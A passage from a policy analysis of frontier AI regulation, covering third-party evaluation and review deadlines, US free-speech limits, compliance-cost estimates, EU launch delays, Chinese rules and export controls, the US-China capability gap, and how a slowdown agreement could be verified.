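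These points answer the charge that the rules are designed to shut out small rivals, but they do less to rule out weak enforcement that suits the large companies. The provisions are better evidence on that question than anyone's motives. Under Anthropic's framework, a company would normally choose its own evaluator. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random, but does not make this a requirement. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend it to cheaper models that had dangerous abilities. Because a "large" developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not need a safety framework.

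### Too few inspectors, and what happens when time runs out

Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act allows for this by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, yet many people who understand frontier training have worked in it. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which should attract applicants but gives them less reason to be careful.

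The shortage of evaluators looks more manageable because only a few companies would count as very large, and Britain has already staffed a testing institute. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on one client, and would eventually like a government agency to do the evaluations.

Review deadlines are risky until there are enough inspectors. A 1938 American law allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug.

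Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness as the 1938 law, because it would end after a set number of days even if testing was unfinished, unless the agency extended it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would not have to wait for approval. It could publish its report on the day of release, and the verifier's next assessment might be nearly six months away.

A review without a deadline lets officials hold back a model indefinitely without ever refusing it, which is one of the complaints about the current federal review before release. A law could start the review period only when the company's file is complete and allow the regulator one extension if it gives written reasons. The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator still hasn't decided. A limited release might then be acceptable for a hosted model, but open weights should stay unpublished until someone has decided.

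### What the US Constitution allows

American courts scrutinize licenses to publish much more strictly than licenses to run a nuclear reactor. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a state board that licensed films had to decide quickly, get a prompt ruling from a court and prove its case there. In 1999, a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

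Requiring a licence to publish open weights or a research paper is the part of a licensing system most likely to fail in court. Requiring a licence to train a model is more likely to survive, because it regulates what a company does with its computers rather than what it tells people. Federal law already requires laboratories to register before they work with dangerous pathogens such as anthrax, even for pure research. A company could argue that training a model is an essential step in producing speech, and no court has settled the question.

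The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could conflict with the *Freedman* rule. If a provisional order stopped a company from publishing weights, the company might have to wait up to 45 days for a court to review the order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether this covers a claim that a particular order violates free speech. Congress could reduce the risk by letting courts immediately review any order against publication, while keeping the delay for orders that only halt training or internal use.

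Inspections and compulsory reports raise separate legal problems. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, except in industries the government has long regulated closely. AI is not obviously such an industry, so a law that placed government evaluators inside laboratories would need clear limits on what they could search. In 2024, an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A company would have a weaker case against reporting the results of a hacking test, which are facts, than against having to publish its view of how much risk is acceptable.

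## Effects on the cost and speed of innovation

Companies spend money and time on licences, audits and filings, and which companies have to do so depends on whether the rules cover development or use. Rules on development mostly affect a few large companies, because few others can afford to train a model above the usual thresholds. Rules on use affect any firm that builds or buys AI for a regulated purpose, and many of those firms are small.

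### Who pays

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compared official estimates for one proposed rule on building AI and one on using it. Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters. It expected at most 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, this would have cost the whole industry about $500,000 a year.

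California's rules on automated decisions apply far more widely. The state's economists expected 13,082 to 52,326 businesses to have to comply, and each to spend $21,874 to $32,810 on programming in the first year. The total would be $286 million to $1.7 billion.

Both estimates may be too low. Industry groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too few, and Rinehart got mostly higher figures when he asked three language models to act as compliance officers, though these are also guesses. But even if the true total were a hundred times the Commerce Department's figure, it would be $50 million, well below the smallest estimate for California.

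A fixed compute threshold will cover more developers over time. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But rules on developers can save small firms money. If a developer has to test its model and give customers good documentation, the businesses that build on the model don't each have to work out what it can do.

### A large model and a small firm

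The most detailed published estimate of what development rules cost is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it estimates €644,042 for extra internal evaluations, €410,201 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of the roughly €2 billion the group thought a company would have to invest to build such a model.

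This share looks small partly because the €2 billion includes chips that the company can reuse. It is stricter to compare the €1.4 million with the cost of one training run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. At $1.20 to the euro, €1.4 million would be about 0.35 per cent of that.

The Future Society, which favours stricter rules, made its estimate before the EU had settled the final law. It used a European Parliament draft that it considered the most demanding version under discussion, which should push the figure up. But it left out the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft, which could be much larger than the cost of paperwork.

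The compliance estimate also left out the cost of delay. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on national AI capability, describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rate in Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, leaving such a cluster idle for one day would cost $4.8 million, nearly three times the estimated compliance cost. The real loss would be smaller because a company can usually give the chips other work while officials read a report. Still, a developer has more reason to worry about the length of a review than about the cost of preparing for it.

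The largest cost of complying with rules on use is usually a quality management system, which consists of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank whose cost study the Commission used, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament who criticised the draft Act, put the average turnover of a small or medium-sized European firm at €10 million. However, 94 per cent of these firms are microenterprises, which the EU defines as having fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

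| | Developer of a 10²⁶ FLOP model | Firm with €10 million turnover | Firm with €2 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | €1.4 million per model | €193,000–330,000 | €193,000–330,000 |
| As a share | About 0.35% of a $490 million training run | 1.9–3.3% of a year's turnover | 9.7–16.5% of a year's turnover |
| Maintenance each year | Not estimated | 0.7% of turnover | 3.6% of turnover |

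The figures for small firms are close to a worst case. As CEPS points out, only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, and a firm that already has one pays much less. A bakery that buys software to sort job applications doesn't need one. The Act also lets microenterprises use a simplified version, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this option to other small and medium-sized firms.

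Much of the public argument over the Act's cost comes from disagreement about whether to count quality management. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000, roughly the top estimate for setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance. The European Commission's *Impact assessment* put the cost of meeting the main requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Commission staff said they had left out quality management because most companies making AI systems already had it, according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a WIRED article by Khari Johnson. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a new company selling software to recruiters.

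### Official savings from the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that providers of high-risk systems would together pay €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the AI changes in the Digital Omnibus, as first proposed, would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

Between half and three-quarters of the saving came from one change, which would have replaced companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies would each save €1,000 a year. Its evidence for this was weak, because answers to its survey varied widely and large companies were over-represented. If the true figure were €200, this saving would fall from €223 million to €45 million.

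Another €68 million to €204 million in savings came from postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready. Companies in the survey expected compliance to cost more without standards, and the Commission estimated an average increase of 34 per cent from their answers. The saving lasts only for the period when the rules would otherwise have applied without standards. None of the savings for businesses came from the duties on developers of large models.

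### What happened to investment after the GDPR

The best-studied comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It is only an analogy for AI regulation, and because it covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, its effects are a better guide to broad rules on using AI than to duties that apply to only a few AI developers.

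*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found fewer and smaller investments in young EU technology companies relative to American ones. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) covers 97,717 deals in 24 EU countries and the United States from 2014 to 2019, according to the NBER summary *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). It found that after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13 per cent, or about $1.6 billion a year.

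European investors did not significantly cut their investment in EU companies. The drop in American investment also shrank over time, and Americans more often joined deals that Europeans led. Data-related companies and companies raising money for the first time lost the most investment. The results are consistent with distant investors struggling to judge how much the new law would cost companies they didn't know well, and partly learning to manage this difficulty.

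In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) review a wider range of research for the Brookings Institution. One study of 61 countries found that the GDPR reduced profits by an average of 8 per cent at companies heavily exposed to EU markets. The effect was larger for small technology firms, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. Other researchers found that the GDPR increased demand for privacy technology. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence on regulation mixed, but find more consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules discourages investment.

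If uncertainty about regulation slows innovation, a clear duty may do less damage than a vague threat. The secret criteria for American review before release would then be a problem, even though the review is officially voluntary. The EU's postponement means companies don't have to comply without standards, but it also shows them that legal deadlines can move.

### Early studies of AI rules

There is less research on AI rules themselves. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined six years of data on approvals, patents and venture funding for AI medical devices. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU announced the Act, except for a difference between EU and non-EU averages in one dataset. This is some evidence against the claim that the announcement alone scared companies away. But makers of medical devices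 were used to heavy regulation, and the Act's main duties on such products don't start until August 2028.

In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent said they had not. The main reasons were data handling and safety checks, so the answers probably reflect the GDPR as well as AI rules. The survey doesn't establish whether users lost valuable features or were spared ones that mishandled their data.

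### Delayed launches in Europe

People often cite late product launches as proof that the AI Act slows innovation. In the best-known cases from 2023 to 2025, companies and regulators mostly pointed to other laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks from 31 March 2023 | Data protection: an order from the Italian regulator |
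| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its wider launch | Data protection: questions from the Irish regulator |
| Meta AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024; a limited version arrived in March 2025 | Data protection: the Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that can process images | Withheld from July 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; press reports pointed to data protection |
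| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in March 2025, five months after the United States | Competition: the Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months after the United States | OpenAI named no particular law |

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all these launches and postponements. Bard reached Europe before lawmakers had agreed on the Act's text. Companies might still have held products back while they prepared for the Act. Sora could be an example, though it was also unavailable at first in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply.

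A company's own explanation also calls for some caution. Apple said the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products, could force it to weaken privacy and security. But Apple was also lobbying against the law, and the same software update added support for several European languages that many customers would have needed anyway.

These six cases are not a full count and leave out products that companies quietly dropped. They also predate the Commission's power to enforce the rules on models. A foreign government caused one of the clearest interruptions for European customers, who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks in the summer of 2026 because of the American export directive.

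### China's cycles of control and growth

In China, a company has to allow time for filing before it opens a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator's decision, and lawyers usually tell clients to expect the process to take several months. Baidu let invited users try its Ernie Bot in March 2023. It opened the bot to everyone only on 31 August, two weeks after the Measures took effect, partly because it had to wait for the government to finish writing the rules.

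Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which describes the pace as accelerating. The Measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly average rose less sharply, from about 14 to about 20. The totals exclude companies that gave up or were still waiting.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind:

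| Period | Economy and technology | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year; China trying to catch up in AI | Few rules, heavy state support |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021; Chinese lead in facial recognition | Crackdown on technology companies; binding rules on recommendation algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Weak growth, high youth unemployment and the shock of ChatGPT | Softer rules on generative AI; general AI law delayed |
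| Since early 2025 | DeepSeek's success, but a weak economy | Signs of tighter control, with an uncertain direction |

The Interim Measures are the clearest example. The April 2023 draft required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version three months later was much easier to meet. The overall pattern is less certain, because it covers only four periods and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was just 2.3 per cent.

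Simple comparisons over time in China are misleading if Carnegie is right that the government tightens rules when it thinks the economy can bear it. Strict rules would then tend to coincide with strong growth, even if they slow companies down.

### Whether rules increase trust and adoption

Regulation could also speed up the use of AI. A hospital can't easily check whether a diagnostic system works as its seller claims, so it may buy nothing. If the law requires proper testing and penalises false claims, the hospital has more reason to buy, and careful sellers gain customers from careless ones. The European Commission argued this in 2021, predicting that the AI Act would promote trust among the customers of companies that use AI.

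There is little direct evidence for that forecast. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen mention research linking some privacy rules to small increases in consumer trust, but a customer who trusts a company slightly more may not buy anything new. The argument is stronger for rules on use than for rules on development. A hospital cares whether a system misses tumours, while secure storage of the underlying model's weights mainly protects other people.

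### When countries differ in more than their rules

Europe has stricter AI rules and fewer leading AI companies than the United States, but the shortage of companies alone doesn't show what effect the rules had. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. S&P Global (2026) reports that European investors often lack funds large enough for a growing company's later funding rounds. Many of these differences predate the AI Act.

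Capital matters more each year because training costs keep rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the EU repealed the AI Act, a European start-up that can't raise such sums would not become a frontier developer. American controls on chip exports limit what Chinese companies can train, whatever Chinese regulators allow. Researchers also move between countries for salaries, colleagues and visas.

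Comparing changes instead of levels helps only if nothing else changed at the same time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT set off an investment boom in the United States from late 2022. A study of the years before and after the proposal could therefore find a relative decline in European start-ups even if the Act had deterred nobody. Investment totals are also easily distorted. IT infrastructure appeared to take 65 per cent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that the share was only 28 per cent in figures for the EU's member states. A single entry for one investing country accounted for most of the difference.

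A fairer test will be possible after December 2027, when the EU's rules on hiring and lending software are due to start. Researchers could compare European sellers of that software with European sellers of similar products that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk, since both groups draw on the same investors and workers. Sales to European employers and banks would also give some evidence of whether the rules affect buyers' trust in the software. Rules on development are harder to study this way because so few companies train the largest models that one company's good or bad year could decide the result.

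## Effects on competition between countries

Many American opponents of slower AI development argue that it would give China the lead. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump has denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes a similar argument. Amodei wants slower development but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

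The simplest form of the competition argument is that a rule delays American laboratories while Chinese laboratories keep working, so the American lead shrinks by the length of the delay. How far this holds depends on the stage the rule covers. Requiring a bank to test a lending model does not slow research. A review before release makes customers wait, but the developer's staff can keep using the model. Rules on securing weights may protect a lead, since anyone who steals a model gets it without paying to train it. The argument applies mainly to rules that delay training or internal use, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one.

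### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measured it using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

More recent estimates of the gap depend on the index used. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the best American models on Epoch's index. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks, at which K3 is strong.

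These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 is now. The time China will need to match today's best American model can be longer. scaling01's central estimates were that Chinese developers would match Mythos between 8.6 and 11 months after Anthropic announced it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

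In an evaluation published in May 2026, the US testing centre CAISI estimated that Chinese AI models were about eight months behind. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objected that only the US government could run some of the benchmarks.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent in October. These percentages are differences in scores, so they can't be converted directly into months.

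### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

Suppose every day of waiting is a day of lost progress, and the rival's pace does not change. Then:

remaining lead = starting lead − (number of waits × length of each wait)

| Starting lead | Lead after one 60-day wait | Lead after one 90-day wait | 60-day waits needed to use up the lead | 90-day waits needed to use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
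| 1.5 months | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| 5 months | 3 months | 2 months | 3 | 2 |
| 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | 4 | 3 |
| 9 months | 7 months | 6 months | 5 | 3 |

A single wait would not use up the lead unless the lead is as short as the Artificial Analysis index suggests. But if there were a wait on every generation, and a laboratory trained two markedly stronger models a year, a lead of five to nine months would run out in one to two and a half years.

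But the table overstates the loss, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a 60 to 90 day wait on every improvement from January 2027. In the model, the waits delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would leave 2 to 3.5 months of a seven-month lead, and at most 1.5 months of a five-month lead. Lifland calls both delay estimates highly uncertain.

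The subtraction also treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gain, but if they learn from American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

Chips are a separate constraint on China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A waiting period would not change these figures, but looser export controls on chips might. Amodei therefore wants both slower development and stricter chip controls. Mowshowitz names three bills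 that Amodei supports for this purpose. Anthropic gains commercially if Chinese rivals lack chips, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the race as beyond question.

It is also unclear what the winner of the race would gain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in frontier models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

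The American lead of five to nine months looks long enough for a short precaution but too short for the delays that many people worried about AI want. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Either delay would use up the American lead unless China also slowed down.

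### Customers who lose access

A country's AI rules can also weaken its competitive position by driving away foreign customers. European complaints about access began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Companies outside that group could not use it to find flaws in their own software. The EU's AI Act did not help them because the Commission can take a model off the market but cannot make a developer offer one.

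In June the US export-control directive cut off foreign customers who were already using Anthropic's models. They regained access within weeks, but Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that will be hard to repair. Other companies quickly took advantage of this distrust. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

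Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that the directive may have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open models. They also had a financial reason, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*. Advertisements and prices don't measure how many customers switched. But the harm to American companies' reputation came from a sudden order without published reasons. A review with known criteria and deadlines would probably have done less harm.

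### Chinese open weights in American products

American companies are adopting Chinese models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that cites Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

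American rules on developers mostly don't affect Chinese open-weight models. The state laws put no duties on a company that downloads a model and builds it into an app, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory in Beijing. Many of the models also used too little training compute to reach the legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025 from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai took between 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is at most about a twentieth of California's threshold and less than half of the EU's. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is much larger and may be closer to the thresholds.

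According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Safeguards on a hosted American model may therefore delay an attacker by only about that long. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese models exposes the limits of safeguards that developers control.

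Rules on use can reach Chinese models because they bind the American organisations that run them. The House chairs recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Lawfare reports that Congress has already ordered DeepSeek's models out of Pentagon systems, and that seven senators cited as a precedent the programme that removed Huawei equipment from American networks. Models are harder to find than network equipment, though, because a company can retrain one and sell it under another name. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still limit the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

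The race argument is strongest for open-weight models. If the United States required a licence to publish them, its developers would publish fewer, while anyone could still download Chinese models. But Tech Policy Press points out that American companies had already left much of this market to China by choice, keeping even their older models closed. The House chairs want the United States to build more open models of its own.

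### China's export controls

China may itself restrict the supply of these models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The proposal covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) finds that the draft targets the strongest systems.

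China's draft rules on AI exports would apply when technology is transferred abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers running a restricted model on overseas servers but not using it through a programming interface. A customer in Berlin could send questions to a restricted model in Hangzhou but might not be able to download it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the proposal, an account linked to state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

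The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) likewise calls the controls "not the end of open weight". China has reasons to keep releasing open models. Tech Policy Press notes that they win goodwill and business abroad, and that laboratories short of chips struggle to serve many users themselves.

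If the draft takes effect, officials could check an open-weight model before its release, a power the Interim Measures may not give them. However, an export review is meant to protect China's technological position, so officials might approve a model that is good at hacking and hold back a harmless one with a valuable new design. American companies that build on Chinese models would keep the copies they have, but Chinese officials could decide whether those companies get the next version.

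### Whether EU and California rules spread

Companies sometimes follow one strict law everywhere because this is cheaper than making different products for different markets. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. It should be strongest for rules on how AI is built, because a company usually trains a model once for all its customers. If Anthropic secures a model's weights to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, it also protects the model that people use in Texas. If a company tests a model for biological-weapons knowledge before a European launch, it also learns about the model it sells in India.

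Duties on services are easier to confine to one country. A developer can show a notice only to European users, or launch late in Europe, as Apple and Meta did under other EU laws.

There is little evidence that these laws have changed how companies develop models worldwide. Several large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so it is unclear how much California's law added to the frameworks they now publish there. It is easier to trace how lawmakers have copied each other. New York and Illinois took most of the text of their laws from California's, and South Korea chose the same compute threshold. Britain has so far declined to legislate.

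These rules put American companies at a disadvantage only where Chinese competitors escape them. The EU's rules on models apply to a Chinese developer that offers its weights in Europe, although the safety duties normally don't cover models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Whether companies move away

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several offices there.

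There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or a training run to escape an AI law. Moving would often achieve little, because the EU and South Korea regulate foreign companies that serve their markets. A law that applied only to training inside a country would be easier to avoid, since a company could rent a data centre elsewhere. California's SB 53 has not driven OpenAI or Anthropic out of San Francisco, but this is weak evidence that AI laws don't drive developers away, because SB 53 requires so little.

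Controls on chips have had a clearer effect on where companies train their models. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly by using American computing power in foreign data centres. A strict licensing law might similarly lead American companies to move training abroad, but they would need large supplies of chips and electricity there, and the United States could restrict chip exports.

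### What an agreement with China would change

If the United States and China imposed the same wait, the gap between them would stay roughly the same, however many generations of AI models the wait applied to. If China cheated and American officials noticed within one generation, the United States would lose about as much progress as it could have made during one wait, which is two or three months' worth at most. A country with a seven-month lead could take that risk.

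Having both countries wait equally long is less attractive to China, because it would preserve the American lead. Chinese leaders might ask for access to better chips in return, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two governments negotiate. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if talks failed.

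The two governments are far from such a deal. Their first formal dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither side agreed to slow down. Before the meeting, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering", Lee reports.

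The next U.S.-China AI talks were due in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

How hard a promise is to verify depends heavily on the stage it covers:

| Promise | What the other country could check from outside | What it would need access to see |
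|---|---|---|
| Test models before public release | Release dates, and the model's behaviour once anyone can use it | The tests done before release |
| Limit training compute | The size and power use of known data centres | What the chips were doing, and whether there are hidden sites |
| Wait before using a model to build the next one | Almost nothing | Access logs and research systems |
| Report serious incidents | Attacks that reach outside victims | Failures that stay inside the laboratory |

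Promises about public use are the easiest to check, because officials can open an account or download the weights. A limit on training is much harder to verify. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips, each performing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach California's threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

A company could complete the whole training run, which takes about 29 days, between two quarterly inspections. From outside, a data centre training a model can also look much like one using a model to answer customers' questions.

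Amodei thinks the key to verifying any promise to slow down is to give evaluators access like that of employees, but neither government would readily let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests faster work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other check each other's compliance.

Both governments also lack an agency that could run such an agreement. Asia Society points out that CAISI can evaluate models but cannot control their release, and that China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks. It suggests that technical exchanges may be easiest to begin with nuclear and biological dangers, because neither country wants others to acquire such weapons. Hacking is more sensitive, because each government would have to discuss abilities it may want to use against the other.
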